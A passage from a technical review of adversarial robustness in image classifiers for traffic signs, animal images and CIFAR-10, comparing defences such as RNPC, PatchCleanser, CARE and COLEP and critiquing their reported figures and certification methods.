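The test set of 2,761 images may also be easier than the official one. That number is not a multiple of 30, so at least one physical sign probably appears in more than one part of the data. If Chen and Zhao split the data by image, the training data included other pictures of most of the test signs.

On clean images, NPC scored 99.57% and RNPC 99.49%. The attack was ℓ∞ PGD with 50 steps of 2/255 and budgets from 0.03 to 0.11, or about 8 to 28 brightness levels. It was designed to make the networks predict one attribute wrongly at a time. NPC and RNPC did about equally well under attack, although RNPC should have clearly outperformed NPC because it can tolerate one wrong attribute on GTSRB-Sub. Both beat two other attribute-based models at small budgets, but their lead shrank as the budget grew.

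This happened because attacking one attribute also damaged the others. Chen and Zhao call this attack propagation and attribute it to spurious correlations. In GTSRB-Sub, every diamond-shaped sign is white, so the colour network can learn to recognise "white" partly from the diamond shape. A change that hides the shape then causes an error in the colour network too, and two wrong attributes exceed the radius of 1.

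RNPC did much better on an artificial dataset in which each picture shows five handwritten digits and each digit is an attribute. That dataset has a distance of 5 and a radius of 2. With one digit attacked at a budget of 0.11, RNPC stayed above 80% while NPC fell below 40%. A sign's attributes are probably harder to separate because its colour, shape and text overlap, whereas each digit occupies its own part of the picture.

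To reduce attack propagation, Chen and Zhao used a form of adversarial training. For each attack, the program picks one attribute at random, creates images that disguise it, and trains the networks on these images along with clean ones. A network trained on diamonds with a disguised colour is less likely to treat shape and colour as one property. After this training, attacking one attribute harmed the others much less, and both NPC and RNPC outperformed the other two models at every budget. Chen and Zhao describe this training only for their own two models, so it probably accounts for part of the lead.

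Their attack targets single attributes rather than the final label, so it tests the theory more than the whole system. An attacker could run PGD through RNPC's final formula, which is differentiable, and search for a combination of attribute errors that changes the class. Chen and Zhao also suggest increasing the distance between classes by listing an attribute twice, though they call this naive. If two detectors for the same attribute share a weakness, one change will fool both. New attributes visible in a separate part of the sign would help more, but someone has to label them.

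### Patches and what a proof can cover

PGD changes every pixel slightly, but a vandal is more likely to change a small patch of a sign completely. Saxena and colleagues used PatchCleanser, a certified defence against such patches. It covers parts of the picture with blank squares and compares the resulting labels.

For a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image, the defence uses 36 masks of 9×9 pixels. The masks start five pixels apart, so at least one hides the patch completely wherever it is. Before certifying a clean image, the defence checks the predicted label under every mask and every pair of masks, which takes 666 predictions. If all 666 are correct, no patch of that size can change the defence's answer.

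When a mask hides the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the predicted label is correct and stays correct under any second mask. A different mask may leave the patch visible and give a wrong label, but adding the mask that hides the patch changes the label back to the correct one. PatchCleanser accepts a dissenting label only if it stays the same under every second mask, so it rejects the wrong label.

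The masking defence works badly on ordinary sign classifiers because a mask can hide the digits. In a small network, masks near the border caused error rates of about 3%, but the four masks over the centre caused error rates of 50% to 59%. A sign loses its certificate if even one of 666 answers is wrong, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test sample.

Saxena and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the defence unchanged and retrains the classifier on images covered by random pairs of the same masks. In half the cases, one of the two masks comes from the middle of the picture. The network therefore has to learn from whatever part of the symbol remains visible. The results on 2,000 test images, for a patch covering 2.4% of the picture, were:

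| ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a patch attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| Training with masks | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

For the retrained system, true robust accuracy lies between 60.0% and 85.7%. The upper limit is probably loose, because the attack optimised each patch against the undefended network at one random position. An attacker who tried many positions and accounted for the masks would probably reduce accuracy further. Before the retraining, adding PatchCleanser had slightly reduced the ordinary network's accuracy under attack, which was 76.6% without the defence.

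The certificate does not cover two separate stickers, one larger sticker, or a faint change across the whole sign. It also does not cover patches that are printed and photographed, since all the patches in this study were digital.

### From image files to signs on the road

PGD assumes that the attacker can edit the picture between the camera and the classifier. Someone with that access to a car's computer could change the label directly. An attacker at the roadside can change only the sign, and the change has to work from different distances and angles, in different light, and through a camera that the attacker does not control. A difference of a few brightness levels would often disappear in the camera's noise or when the software resizes the picture.

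The KEMLP researchers tested several networks on more visible changes. They took stickers that Kevin Eykholt and others had designed in 2018 to fool a classifier and pasted them digitally onto 40 pictures of American stop signs. They also tested changes in contrast and fog on their German signs. The table gives results for the main networks without KEMLP:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | Stickers | Contrast | Fog |
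|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 43.13% | 5% | 57.61% | 76.23% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 93.72% | 71.76% | 37.5% | 31.97% | 59.05% |
| Adversarial, 16/255 | 84.54% | 71.89% | 50% | 34.31% | 56.58% |
| Against 5×5 patches | 97.43% | 28.76% | 90% | 62.24% | 73.95% |

The network trained against patches did worst under PGD and best against stickers. Adversarial training helped somewhat against stickers but made the networks much worse when the contrast changed. On CIFAR-10, however, robust networks tended to handle corruptions better than ordinary ones. Anyone choosing a sign classifier by PGD score alone would have picked one of the two that did worst with altered contrast and in fog.

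KEMLP raised the ordinary network's accuracy on the 40 stickered signs from 5% (2 signs) to 87.5% (35 signs). With so few signs, the 95% interval around the 87.5% figure runs from about 74% to 95%. The stickers were the original ones from 2018, and nobody redesigned them to fool the defended networks or KEMLP's detectors.

The usual reply to doubts about realism is that a PGD test measures the worst case and does not predict how often attacks will succeed. If a classifier provably withstands every change of up to eight levels, it also withstands any camera noise or compression error within that limit. That guarantee is useful to an engineer even if no attacker has access to the camera.

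The worst case among changes inside the budget limits the damage from any change inside it, but not from the many ordinary conditions that fall outside it, such as fog, low sun or a piece of tape. If a sign's white areas have a brightness of 220 and its digits a brightness of 20, halving the contrast moves both by 50 levels. Stickers change a few pixels by even more.

GTSRB allows a more realistic digital test, because it has 30 pictures of each physical sign, taken as the car approached. PGD and the patch attack by Saxena and colleagues compute a new change for every picture. An evaluator could instead design one sticker per sign, scale it to fit all 30 pictures, and count how many the classifier still labels correctly. This would test whether the attack still works as distance and viewing angle change. It would also show how early the classifier recognises the sign, which matters more in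 a moving car than average accuracy over separate pictures.

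## Results on animals and their attributes

A successful attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier gives an evaluator little to examine besides the wrong label. AwA2 lists 85 attributes for every animal, so the evaluator can run an attribute predictor on the attacked picture and check what changed along with the label. If PGD changes a dolphin's label to panda, the predictor may still detect flippers, or it may now detect fur. Defences such as CARE use the attributes to correct the label, so they depend on whether the attack changes the attributes too.

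### How predicted attributes shift

Sadaf Gulshad and several co-authors studied this in three closely related papers: *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues, 2019), *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019) and *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2020). They call the dataset "AwA" and cite a 2009 paper on its predecessor, but their total of 37,322 images matches AwA2. They tested on 9,517 of these images.

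The attack was iterative FGSM, which is ℓ∞ PGD without a random start, at ε = 0.01, 0.06 and 0.12. It raised the loss of an ordinary 152-layer classifier. A separate predictor turned that classifier's features into 85 attribute values, and the attribute-based label was the animal whose row in the AwA2 table was closest to those values. On clean images, the ordinary classifier scored 93.53% and the attribute-based one 93.83%.

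At ε = 0.01, the ordinary classifier fell to 70.54%. The attribute-based one lost about as much, although the attack had ignored it, because both work from the same distorted features. For images that the attack pushed to a wrong label, Gulshad and colleagues compared two distances, using the fifth of the attributes that best distinguished the two animals:

$$d_1 = \|\hat a - a\|_2 \qquad\qquad d_2 = \|\varphi(y') - \varphi(y)\|_2$$

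Here a and â are the predicted attributes before and after the attack, and φ(y) and φ(y′) are the table rows for the right and wrong animals. On AwA2, d₁ was smaller than d₂, so the attributes had moved towards the wrong animal, but not all the way. The first of the papers reports that for most images they ended up closer to the wrong animal's row than to the right one's.

Much of this follows from the set-up, because a nearest-row classifier changes its answer once the predicted attributes pass the midpoint between two rows. An attack therefore doesn't have to move them the whole distance. On CUB, a dataset of 200 kinds of bird, d₁ and d₂ overlapped. Gulshad and colleagues conclude that attributes have to change more when classes are similar. The overlap may also occur because the rows of similar birds lie close together, which makes d₂ small.

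The researchers also ran an object detector on the pictures to find the predicted attributes. In one example, the right and wrong animals were both black, and the detector found "black" in the attacked picture as well. Only the wrong animal had the attribute "has claws", and the detector found no claws. The attack had changed the classifier's internal features without adding claws that a separate network could detect.

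Adversarial training with PGD raised accuracy from 70.54% to 92.15% at ε = 0.01 and from about 5% to about 83% at ε = 0.12. Clean accuracy fell from about 93% to 89%. These figures are hard to believe as measures of robustness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.12 is about 31 brightness levels out of 255, and the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network did barely better than guessing at 32/255. None of the three papers gives the number of steps or the step size. The program may have applied ε to normalised pixel values, in which case 0.01 would be a little over half a brightness level.

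The papers summarise the benefit of adversarial training in a "robust ratio", the accuracy still missing after adversarial training divided by the accuracy the attack removed. The ratio is (93.53 − 92.15)/(93.53 − 70.54), or 0.06, at ε = 0.01, and 0.11 at ε = 0.12, using rounded figures for the latter. Gulshad and colleagues describe it as the share of accuracy recovered, but their formula gives the share not recovered. They conclude that networks become easier to make robust as the perturbation grows, but on these figures adversarial training recovered 94% of the lost accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 89% at ε = 0.12.

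### Attacks on zero-shot classifiers

A zero-shot classifier predicts an image's attributes and picks the class whose description fits them best, so an attacker can change the label by distorting the predicted attributes. *ATZSL* (2019) attacked such classifiers on AwA2 and CUB with methods including FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. *A Deep Dive into Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2020) tried several defences on one well-known model and found that they all helped less on AwA2 than on CUB or the scene dataset SUN.

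Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, attacked three recent models with ℓ∞ PGD. AwA2's standard zero-shot split has 40 seen animals for training and ten unseen ones for testing. When the models had to choose only among the ten unseen animals, their accuracy before the attack was 68.0%, 77.6% and 69.6%. One PGD step lowered it by at most about one percentage point, and five steps lowered it to 0.1% or less. The paper's text gives AwA2's 37,322 images, but its table of splits adds up to 30,475, the size of the original Animals with Attributes dataset.

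The results are harder to interpret when the answer may be any of the 50 animals. Zero-shot models favour the animals they trained on, so evaluators subtract a penalty γ from the scores of all seen classes:

$$\tilde y = \arg\max_{y'} \big[\,\mathrm{score}(x, y') - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}[y' \text{ is seen}]\,\big]$$

They choose γ to balance accuracy on seen and unseen animals, and summarise the two with their harmonic mean, which is zero if either is zero. For ReZSL, one of the three models, the results were:

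| Attack | γ | Unseen animals | Seen animals | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 61.1% | 84.8% | 71.0% |
| PGD, 5 steps | Original | 37.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 5 steps | Chosen again | 31.5% | 35.9% | 33.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | Chosen again | 31.2% | 46.7% | 37.4% |
| Class-bias attack, 5 steps | Chosen again | 5.9% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

Peng and colleagues call the attack's apparent complete success at the original penalty γ spurious, because the same attacked images give a harmonic mean of 33.6% with a smaller γ. The model was also more accurate after ten PGD steps than after five, which suggests that PGD was maximizing the wrong loss. Peng and colleagues' own attack, which does not use the true label, raises the average score of the seen classes relative to that of the unseen classes. It left the model with little accuracy at any γ.

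The 33.6% is only an upper limit on robust accuracy at the new γ, because an attacker who knew the new penalty could include it in the loss and attack the images again. In a fair test, γ is fixed before the attack and the attacker knows its value.

Peng and colleagues also attacked the attributes alone. They moved ReZSL's predicted attributes as far as possible from their original values while keeping the label the same. On unseen AwA2 animals, the mean squared error of the attributes rose from 1.60 to 2.21 in five steps, and ten steps raised it no further. An attacker can therefore falsify some of the attributes that are meant to explain a label without changing the label, though keeping the label fixed limits how far the attributes can move.

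Researchers have disagreed about whether predicting attributes first makes a classifier more robust. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary classifiers with concept bottleneck models, which derive the label from predicted attributes alone. They used CUB, a dataset of birds, and RIVAL-10, which has ten classes matched to those of CIFAR-10. They altered the images with a generative network, either by slightly changing its internal code or by switching attributes on and off. On CUB, the concept model changed its label more often than the ordinary one at every strength tested, but only one of these differences was still significant after correcting for multiple tests. On RIVAL-10, both models hardly ever changed their labels. Adding an attribute layer evidently isn't enough by itself to make a classifier more robust.

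### How CARE combines 114 networks

CARE uses an ordinary classifier for the 50 animals, rather than deriving the label from attributes alone, and adds separate networks to check the classifier's answer. Zhang and colleagues trained 85 of these networks to detect one attribute each and another 28 to recognise groups of animals, such as big cats, taken from WordNet, a database of word meanings. All 114 networks, including the classifier, have 50 layers. Together they produce 163 confidence values, one for each animal, attribute and group.

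CARE links these values through 1,590 rules. In 1,562 of them an animal implies one of its attributes, as in "raccoon implies furry". The other 28 run from a group to its members, as in "big cat implies lion or tiger". Like KEMLP, CARE gives each rule a weight and prefers answers that satisfy the rules. If t₁, …, t_L are the truth values of the 163 statements, their joint probability is

$$P_w(t_1,\dots,t_L) = \frac{1}{Z(w)} \exp\Big(\sum_{f} w_f\, f(t_1,\dots,t_L)\Big)$$

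where f is 1 if a rule is satisfied and 0 if not, w_f is its weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A model of this form is called a Markov logic network. Each network's own output enters the sum too, with weight log(z/(1−z)) for a confidence of z. Without any rules, the statement would then simply have probability z.

Suppose an attack makes the main classifier 90% confident in "panda" and leaves 10% for "dolphin". The two weights are 2.2 and −2.2, which puts "panda" 4.4 points ahead. Suppose also that every rule has weight 1 and the detectors' readings don't change. If "panda" breaks six rules, because the detectors find no fur, no paws and so on, while "dolphin" breaks one, the rules put "dolphin" five points ahead. The total then favours "dolphin" by 0.6 points, which gives it a probability of 65%. With only two or three rules per animal, the rules would not have corrected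 the main classifier's mistake.

An exact calculation would have to add up every combination of truth values. Even if exactly one of the 50 animals has to be true, there are 50 × 2¹¹³ combinations, or about 5 × 10³⁵. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate the result with a graph convolutional network, in which every statement is a node and statements that share a rule are connected. Each node starts with its confidence value multiplied by a learned vector of 512 numbers and exchanges information with its neighbours. The output is a revised probability Q for each statement. Training alternates between adjusting the graph network and adjusting the rule weights. When the weights are fixed, the graph network's parameters θ maximise

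$$-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q_\theta \,\|\, P_w\big) + \eta \sum_i \log Q_\theta(t_i = \text{true value of } t_i)$$

The first term keeps Q close to the distribution that the rules define (KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). The second, weighted by η, rewards correct answers on labelled training images, so the graph network can learn directly which patterns of detector outputs go with which animal, including patterns that no rule describes.

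### Certified accuracy

Zhang and colleagues certified the whole system on their 500 test images with randomized smoothing, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image and 99.9% confidence. Each copy must pass through all 114 networks, so each image requires 1.14 million forward passes.

They compared CARE with five other smoothed classifiers. "Gaussian" is an ordinary network trained on noisy images. SWEEN is a weighted ensemble of six such networks, SmoothAdv adds adversarial training, and Consistency penalises a network whose answers vary from one noisy copy to another. MultiTask is a single network that learns the attributes and groups alongside the animals. With noise of σ = 1.00, the certified accuracies on AwA2 were:

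| Method | ℓ2 radius 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 59.6% | 40.8% | 22.8% | 17.2% |
| SWEEN | 62.2% | 41.8% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 57.2% | 45.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |
| Consistency | 54.0% | 44.0% | 36.0% | 31.6% |
| MultiTask | 51.6% | 45.0% | 34.0% | 29.2% |
| CARE | 87.0% | 78.2% | 61.8% | 56.0% |

CARE's 25.8-point lead at radius 2.0 is far too large to be due to chance on 500 images. The CARE row gives the best result at each radius from three systems whose main classifiers were trained differently, so no single system achieved all four figures. This does not affect the comparison at radius 2.0, because the 61.8% and the 36.0% both come from a main classifier trained with Consistency.

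Most of CARE's lead is present at radius 0, where its Consistency version scored 85.4% and the same main classifier alone scored 54.0%. Of the images each system got right at radius 0, CARE certified 72% at radius 2.0 and the main classifier 67%. If CARE had also certified 67%, it would have scored 57% at radius 2.0, so about four fifths of its gain there comes from recognising more animals under heavy noise. Certified accuracy depends on that ability, but the rules seem to do less to widen the margin around images the main classifier already recognises.

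### Where the zeros come from

In CARE's full results for AwA2, every method's certified accuracy drops to 0.0% beyond a certain radius. With σ = 0.25, CARE has a certified accuracy of 75.0% at radius 0.80 and 0.0% at radius 1.00. This drop comes from the number of noisy copies, not from an attack. That number limits the provable radius even if all the copies get the same prediction.

With n unanimous copies, the lowest probability p compatible with 99.9% confidence is the one at which such agreement would occur only one time in a thousand, so pⁿ = 0.001. The largest radius that anyone can prove is therefore

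$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(0.001^{1/n}\big)$$

For n = 10,000, the probability is 0.99931 and the radius is 3.2σ, which is 0.80 for σ = 0.25, 1.60 for σ = 0.50 and 3.20 for σ = 1.00. The zeros in the table start just beyond 0.80 and 1.60. The σ = 1.00 rows have no zeros because the table stops at 2.4.

The limit for σ = 0.25 is 0.7996, so the column for 0.80 should contain zeros too, but the program probably rounded the radii. If the classifier labelled even one of the 10,000 copies differently, the radius would fall to 0.78, so the 75.0% in that column must be the share of images for which it labelled all 10,000 copies with the right animal. Many of those images may be safe well beyond 0.80, but proving a radius of 1.0 at the same noise level would take about 218,000 copies, all given the same label.

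On GTSRB, Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which raises the limit on the radius to 3.8σ. For σ = 0.12, the limit is 0.46, and the last column above zero is the one for 0.40. Comparing methods beyond the limit requires the rows with a larger σ.

### CARE under actual attacks

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the 500 AwA2 images with PGD, averaging the gradient over 100 noisy copies at each step. The ℓ2 attack had 100 steps of 0.2, and the ℓ∞ attack 40 steps of 1/255. With σ = 1.00, the accuracies were:

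| Method | ℓ2 2.4 | ℓ2 3.0 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 32.8% | 25.8% | 40.4% | 4.4% |
| SWEEN | 34.2% | 28.6% | 41.6% | 6.8% |
| Consistency | 35.0% | 31.6% | 40.0% | 9.2% |
| CARE | 73.4% | 68.6% | 78.8% | 37.2% |

However, the attack on CARE used only the main classifier's gradient. The 113 detectors faced only a transfer attack, because they received images optimized to fool the main classifier. Even so, CARE's advantage at the larger budgets nearly disappeared with less noise. At σ = 0.25, its accuracy was 26.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, compared with 25.4% for SmoothAdv, and 3.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

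Zhang and colleagues attacked all the networks together only on Word50, a set of pictures of 50 five-letter words, by raising the average loss of the word classifier and the five letter detectors. At σ = 0.12 and an ℓ2 budget of 1.2, CARE kept 80.4% accuracy when they attacked the word classifier alone, while its best version kept 52.6% under the joint attack. A stronger attack could directly increase the loss of CARE's final answer, since the graph network is differentiable.

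On AwA2, such an attack would need gradients from 114 networks for 100 noisy copies at each of 100 steps. This would take 1.14 million forward passes per image, as many as certification, plus a backward pass for each. That is a lot of computation, but feasible for a group that has already certified 500 images.

The certificates show that CARE's advantage on AwA2 is real even though the attack is weak. CARE is certified on 56.0% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 2.4, while every other method scores 38.6% or less under PGD at the same budget. CARE's lower bound on robust accuracy is therefore higher than every other method's upper bound.

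### What the rules contribute

CARE has far more networks than the classifiers it beats. To test whether this alone explains the gain, Zhang and colleagues enlarged the SWEEN ensemble from three to 30 networks at σ = 0.50. Its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose only from 46.4% to 48.2%, while CARE with 30 randomly chosen detectors and one main classifier reached 53.6%. At radius 0, CARE reached 85.0%, against SWEEN's 76.8%. Networks that learn different tasks evidently help more than networks that all learn the same one. The gain also grew steadily with the number of detectors. At σ = 1.00 and radius 2.0, certified accuracy was 29.2% with ten detectors, 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all 113.

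Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the reasoning by replacing the graph network with a linear classifier that received the same outputs. At radius 2.0, the best version of this linear classifier scored 36.4%, hardly more than the main classifier alone, and they conclude that the reasoning is necessary.

The linear classifier is a poor benchmark, though. It could have matched the main classifier by copying its answer and ignoring the detectors, but at radius 0 the version with the Consistency classifier scored below that classifier alone at all three noise levels, so something probably went wrong in its training. The linear classifier's published results with a Gaussian main classifier are also identical to MultiTask's at every radius and noise level, so at least one of the two sets is probably a misprint.

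MultiTask is also a weak baseline. Its training loss averages the losses of all its tasks, so if each attribute and group counts as one task, classifying the animal makes up less than 1% of the loss. This could explain why it recognised fewer animals than the plain Gaussian network at σ = 1.00.

The way AwA2 assigns its attributes suggests another explanation for CARE's success. Every picture inherits its animal's row of attributes, so a "furry" detector may have learned to recognise the furry animals rather than fur itself. Either way, the 85 detectors divide the 50 animals in 85 different ways, and each animal's row acts as its codeword. If an attack or noise flips a few detectors' outputs, the remaining pattern still resembles the right row more than any other. Chen and Zhao used this error-correcting principle for traffic signs, and it would work even if the attributes had no meaning.

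An evaluator could test whether CARE's benefit comes from knowledge about animals or from redundancy by giving it a scrambled table, in which each attribute applies to the same number of animals but to randomly chosen ones. If certified accuracy stayed high, the benefit would come from redundancy. Some loss would be expected in any case, because random groups of animals are harder to learn than groups that share a trait such as fur. A second test could keep the real detectors but replace the graph network with an ordinary nonlinear network that has no rules. Zhang and colleagues report neither test.

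Datasets with attributes labelled for each picture would allow a more direct check. RIVAL-10, for example, marks where each of its 18 attributes appears, so an evaluator could cover the tail in a picture and see whether the "tail" detector's output changes. AwA2 can't be used for this test because it lists attributes only by class.

### Why the gains differ between datasets

CARE's certified accuracy exceeds that of the best competing method by about one point to almost 50 points. The table compares them at one radius per dataset. The PDF malware dataset contains harmless and malicious PDF files described by yes-or-no features, and its radius is the number of features the attacker may change.

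| Dataset | Rules | Radius | Best other method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word50 | 1,050 | ℓ2 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| AwA2 | 1,590 | ℓ2 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| GTSRB, 12 classes | 58 | ℓ2 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| PDF malware | 40 | 7 features | 53.8% | 54.5% |

The summary of the CARE paper reports a rise from 22.6% to 54.5% for PDF malware, but 22.6% is SWEEN's result, and MultiTask had already reached 53.8%.

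The gain on GTSRB is 1.1 percentage points, or five of the 486 images. For each radius, Zhang and colleagues chose the best of three noise levels for every method. For CARE, they also chose the best of three main classifiers, which gives it more chances of a lucky result. With the Consistency classifier at σ = 0.25, adding CARE lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.4 from 83.3% to 82.9%. On this evidence, the rules made no clear difference to certified accuracy on traffic signs.

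One reason is that the sign classifiers made fewer errors to correct. On GTSRB, the best competing method classified 99.4% of the images correctly at radius 0, while on AwA2 at σ = 1.00 the best reached 62.2%. The difference in radius matters less than it seems, because AwA2 images are much larger. A change of length 2.0 spread evenly over an AwA2 image alters each pixel value by 1.3 brightness levels, compared with 1.8 for a change of length 0.4 on a 32×32 sign image.

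On signs, there was still room for improvement at larger radii, since CARE certified 51.9% and SmoothAdv 51.6% at radius 1.2. The attributes probably explain more of the difference between animals and signs. On average, an AwA2 animal has 31 attribute rules, and an attribute applies to 18 of the 50 animals. The 12 signs have only 44 attribute rules in total, an average of fewer than four each, and 12 of the 20 sign attributes belong to a single sign. If only the stop sign is octagonal, detecting an octagon amounts to recognizing a stop sign, which the main classifier already does from the same small picture, so a change that hides the stop sign from one network will often hide it from the other.

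On Word50, each letter occupies its own part of the picture, and any three letters are enough to identify the word. The detector for the fourth letter therefore uses evidence that the detector for the first does not. An animal's colour, coat and habitat overlap more than letters do but less than the features of a small sign. This fits the order of the gains, but the networks and radii also differed across the four datasets, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

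### No common test for AwA2

With no leaderboard or agreed budget for AwA2, the studies differ in almost every choice an evaluator can make:

| Study | Test images | Task | Attack or proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulshad and colleagues | 9,517 | 50 animals | ℓ∞, ε from 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Peng and colleagues | Zero-shot split | 10 unseen animals, or all 50 | ℓ∞ PGD, 1 to 10 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues (CARE) | 500 | 50 animals | ℓ2 certificates up to 2.4; PGD with ℓ2 up to 3.0 and ℓ∞ up to 8/255 |

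The undefended network that Gulshad and colleagues attacked kept 70.54% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. At CARE's smallest ℓ∞ budget, the slightly smaller 2/255, Zhang and colleagues' noise-trained Gaussian networks kept only 40% to 47%. This gap is much more likely to reflect a difference in the strength of the attacks than a loss of robustness from training against noise.

Zhang and colleagues have published their code, which other groups could use as a starting point for a common test. These groups would all need to use the same 500 photographs, keep the 224×224 image size, and attack every system through its final answer.

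## One comparison across all three datasets

The COLEP paper by Kang and colleagues is unusual in running the same comparison on GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and AwA2. The systems compared return a list of candidate labels instead of a single label, so Kang and colleagues report how often the list contains the true label and how long the list is.

### Prediction sets and promised coverage

A classifier that hesitates between two classes can answer "cat or dog". Statisticians call such a list a prediction set, and the share of images whose list contains the true label is the coverage. Conformal prediction is a method that turns any classifier's output into lists with a coverage chosen in advance, such as 90%. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, describe the usual version:

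1. Train the classifier, and keep some labelled images aside as a calibration set.
2. Give each calibration image a score that is high when the classifier finds the true label unlikely. The simplest score is one minus the true label's probability.
3. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the target coverage. This score, a quantile of the calibration scores, is the threshold.
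4. For a new image, compute the score of every possible label and list the labels whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 901st lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the list contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

The method works because, if a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true label is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 positions among the calibration scores. The probability that it is no higher than the 901st-lowest calibration score is therefore at least 90%. This guarantee also holds for bad classifiers, but their lists of labels are longer. Coverage means little without the average list length, since a list of all ten CIFAR-10 labels always contains the right one but is useless. The guarantee is also an average over all images, so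 a system with 90% coverage may cover 99% of trucks and only 70% of cats.

Kang and colleagues use a slightly more complicated score, which adds up the probabilities of all labels more likely than y and a random fraction u of y's own:

$$S(x,y) = \sum_{j:\; p_j(x) > p_y(x)} p_j(x) + u\,p_y(x)$$

### How an attack breaks the promise

Attacked images no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration images. PGD lowers the probability of the true label, which pushes that label's score above the threshold calibrated on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, Gendler and colleagues set a coverage target of 90%, but ordinary conformal prediction covered 27.27% of images attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 0.125.

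Their remedy is randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). It applies randomized smoothing to the score, averaging it over copies of the image with noise v of standard deviation σ, and converts the average with Φ⁻¹:

$$\tilde S(x,y) = \Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{v}\,[S(x+v,\,y)]\big)$$

An ℓ2 change of length δ can raise this smoothed score by at most δ/σ, so RSCP raises the threshold by δ/σ. A true label that would have been on the list for the original image therefore stays on it after the attack. With δ/σ = 0.5, for example, an attack can raise an average score of 0.80 to at most 0.91.

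An evaluator can also use the same bound to calculate how far coverage could fall in the worst case if the threshold stays unchanged, which gives the certified coverage. In the CIFAR-10 test, smoothing without a higher threshold raised the measured coverage to 86.78%.

However, a program can only estimate the average from a limited number of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, pointed out that RSCP ignored the error in this estimate, which invalidated its guarantee in practice. Their correction allows for an error of

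$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where N is the number of copies and β the accepted chance of a larger error. For N = 256 and β = 0.001, b is 0.116. Scores cannot exceed 1, so once the threshold on the averaged score is above 0.884, the allowance reaches the maximum and every label passes. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.125, the corrected RSCP listed all ten labels for every image. Yan and colleagues reduced this to 2.29 labels by reshaping the scores before smoothing. More copies help as well. With the 100,000 that Kang and colleagues used for certification, b is only 0.006.

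### How COLEP corrects a probability

COLEP adds attribute detectors and knowledge rules to this procedure, much as KEMLP did for ordinary classification. It feeds the outputs of the main classifier and the detectors into probabilistic circuits, which RNPC also uses. Each circuit handles one kind of attribute, such as the shape of a sign.

For the rule "stop sign implies octagon" with weight w, let p be the main classifier's probability for "stop sign" and o the detector's probability for "octagon". The circuit multiplies every combination that satisfies the rule by eʷ:

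| Stop sign | Octagon | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | p · o · eʷ |
| Yes | No | p · (1 − o) |
| No | Yes | (1 − p) · o · eʷ |
| No | No | (1 − p) · (1 − o) · eʷ |

The corrected probability of a stop sign is the sum of the first two values divided by the sum of all four.

Kang and colleagues give the example of a speed-limit sign that an attacker has altered so that the main classifier is 90% sure it is a stop sign. The octagon detector is not fooled and reports 0. The corrected probability is then

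$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{w}}$$

They present this as a case in which the rule corrects the mistake. But with the weight of 1.5 that they used in their experiments, the probability of "stop sign" is 0.67, so it is still the most likely answer. The probability falls below one half only if the weight w is greater than ln 9, or about 2.2.

Adding circuits would not necessarily help, because COLEP takes a weighted average of their results. If the false stop sign also broke one rule in the colour circuit and one in the content circuit, each of the three circuits would return 0.67, and so the average would also be 0.67. A single circuit containing all three rules would multiply their effects and return 0.09.

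A modest correction can still improve a prediction set, because a label is removed when its score passes the threshold, whether or not its probability crosses one half. The certified bounds show this better than the example. Smoothing limits how far an attacker can move each network's output, and the corrected probability always moves in a known direction when any one output changes. COLEP can therefore use the worst-case output of each network to compute a valid bound on the corrected probability.

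Suppose both networks give 0.9 for a real stop sign and 0.1 for a speed-limit sign, with δ/σ = 0.5 as in the experiments. Without the rule, an attacker could lower the stop sign's probability to 0.78 and raise the speed-limit sign's to 0.22. With the rule, the limits are 0.75 and 0.10. The rule lowers the first limit slightly and the second by more than half, so a threshold can separate the two more easily.

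### Design and results

Kang and colleagues used 12 sign classes from GTSRB and all the classes of the other two datasets. They wrote 28 rules for the signs, 30 for CIFAR-10 (such as which objects have wheels) and 187 for AwA2. They calibrated on 973 images for GTSRB and 1,000 for each of the others, set the target coverage at 90%, and averaged the results over three random seeds. COLEP and the systems they compared it with used networks with the same architecture.

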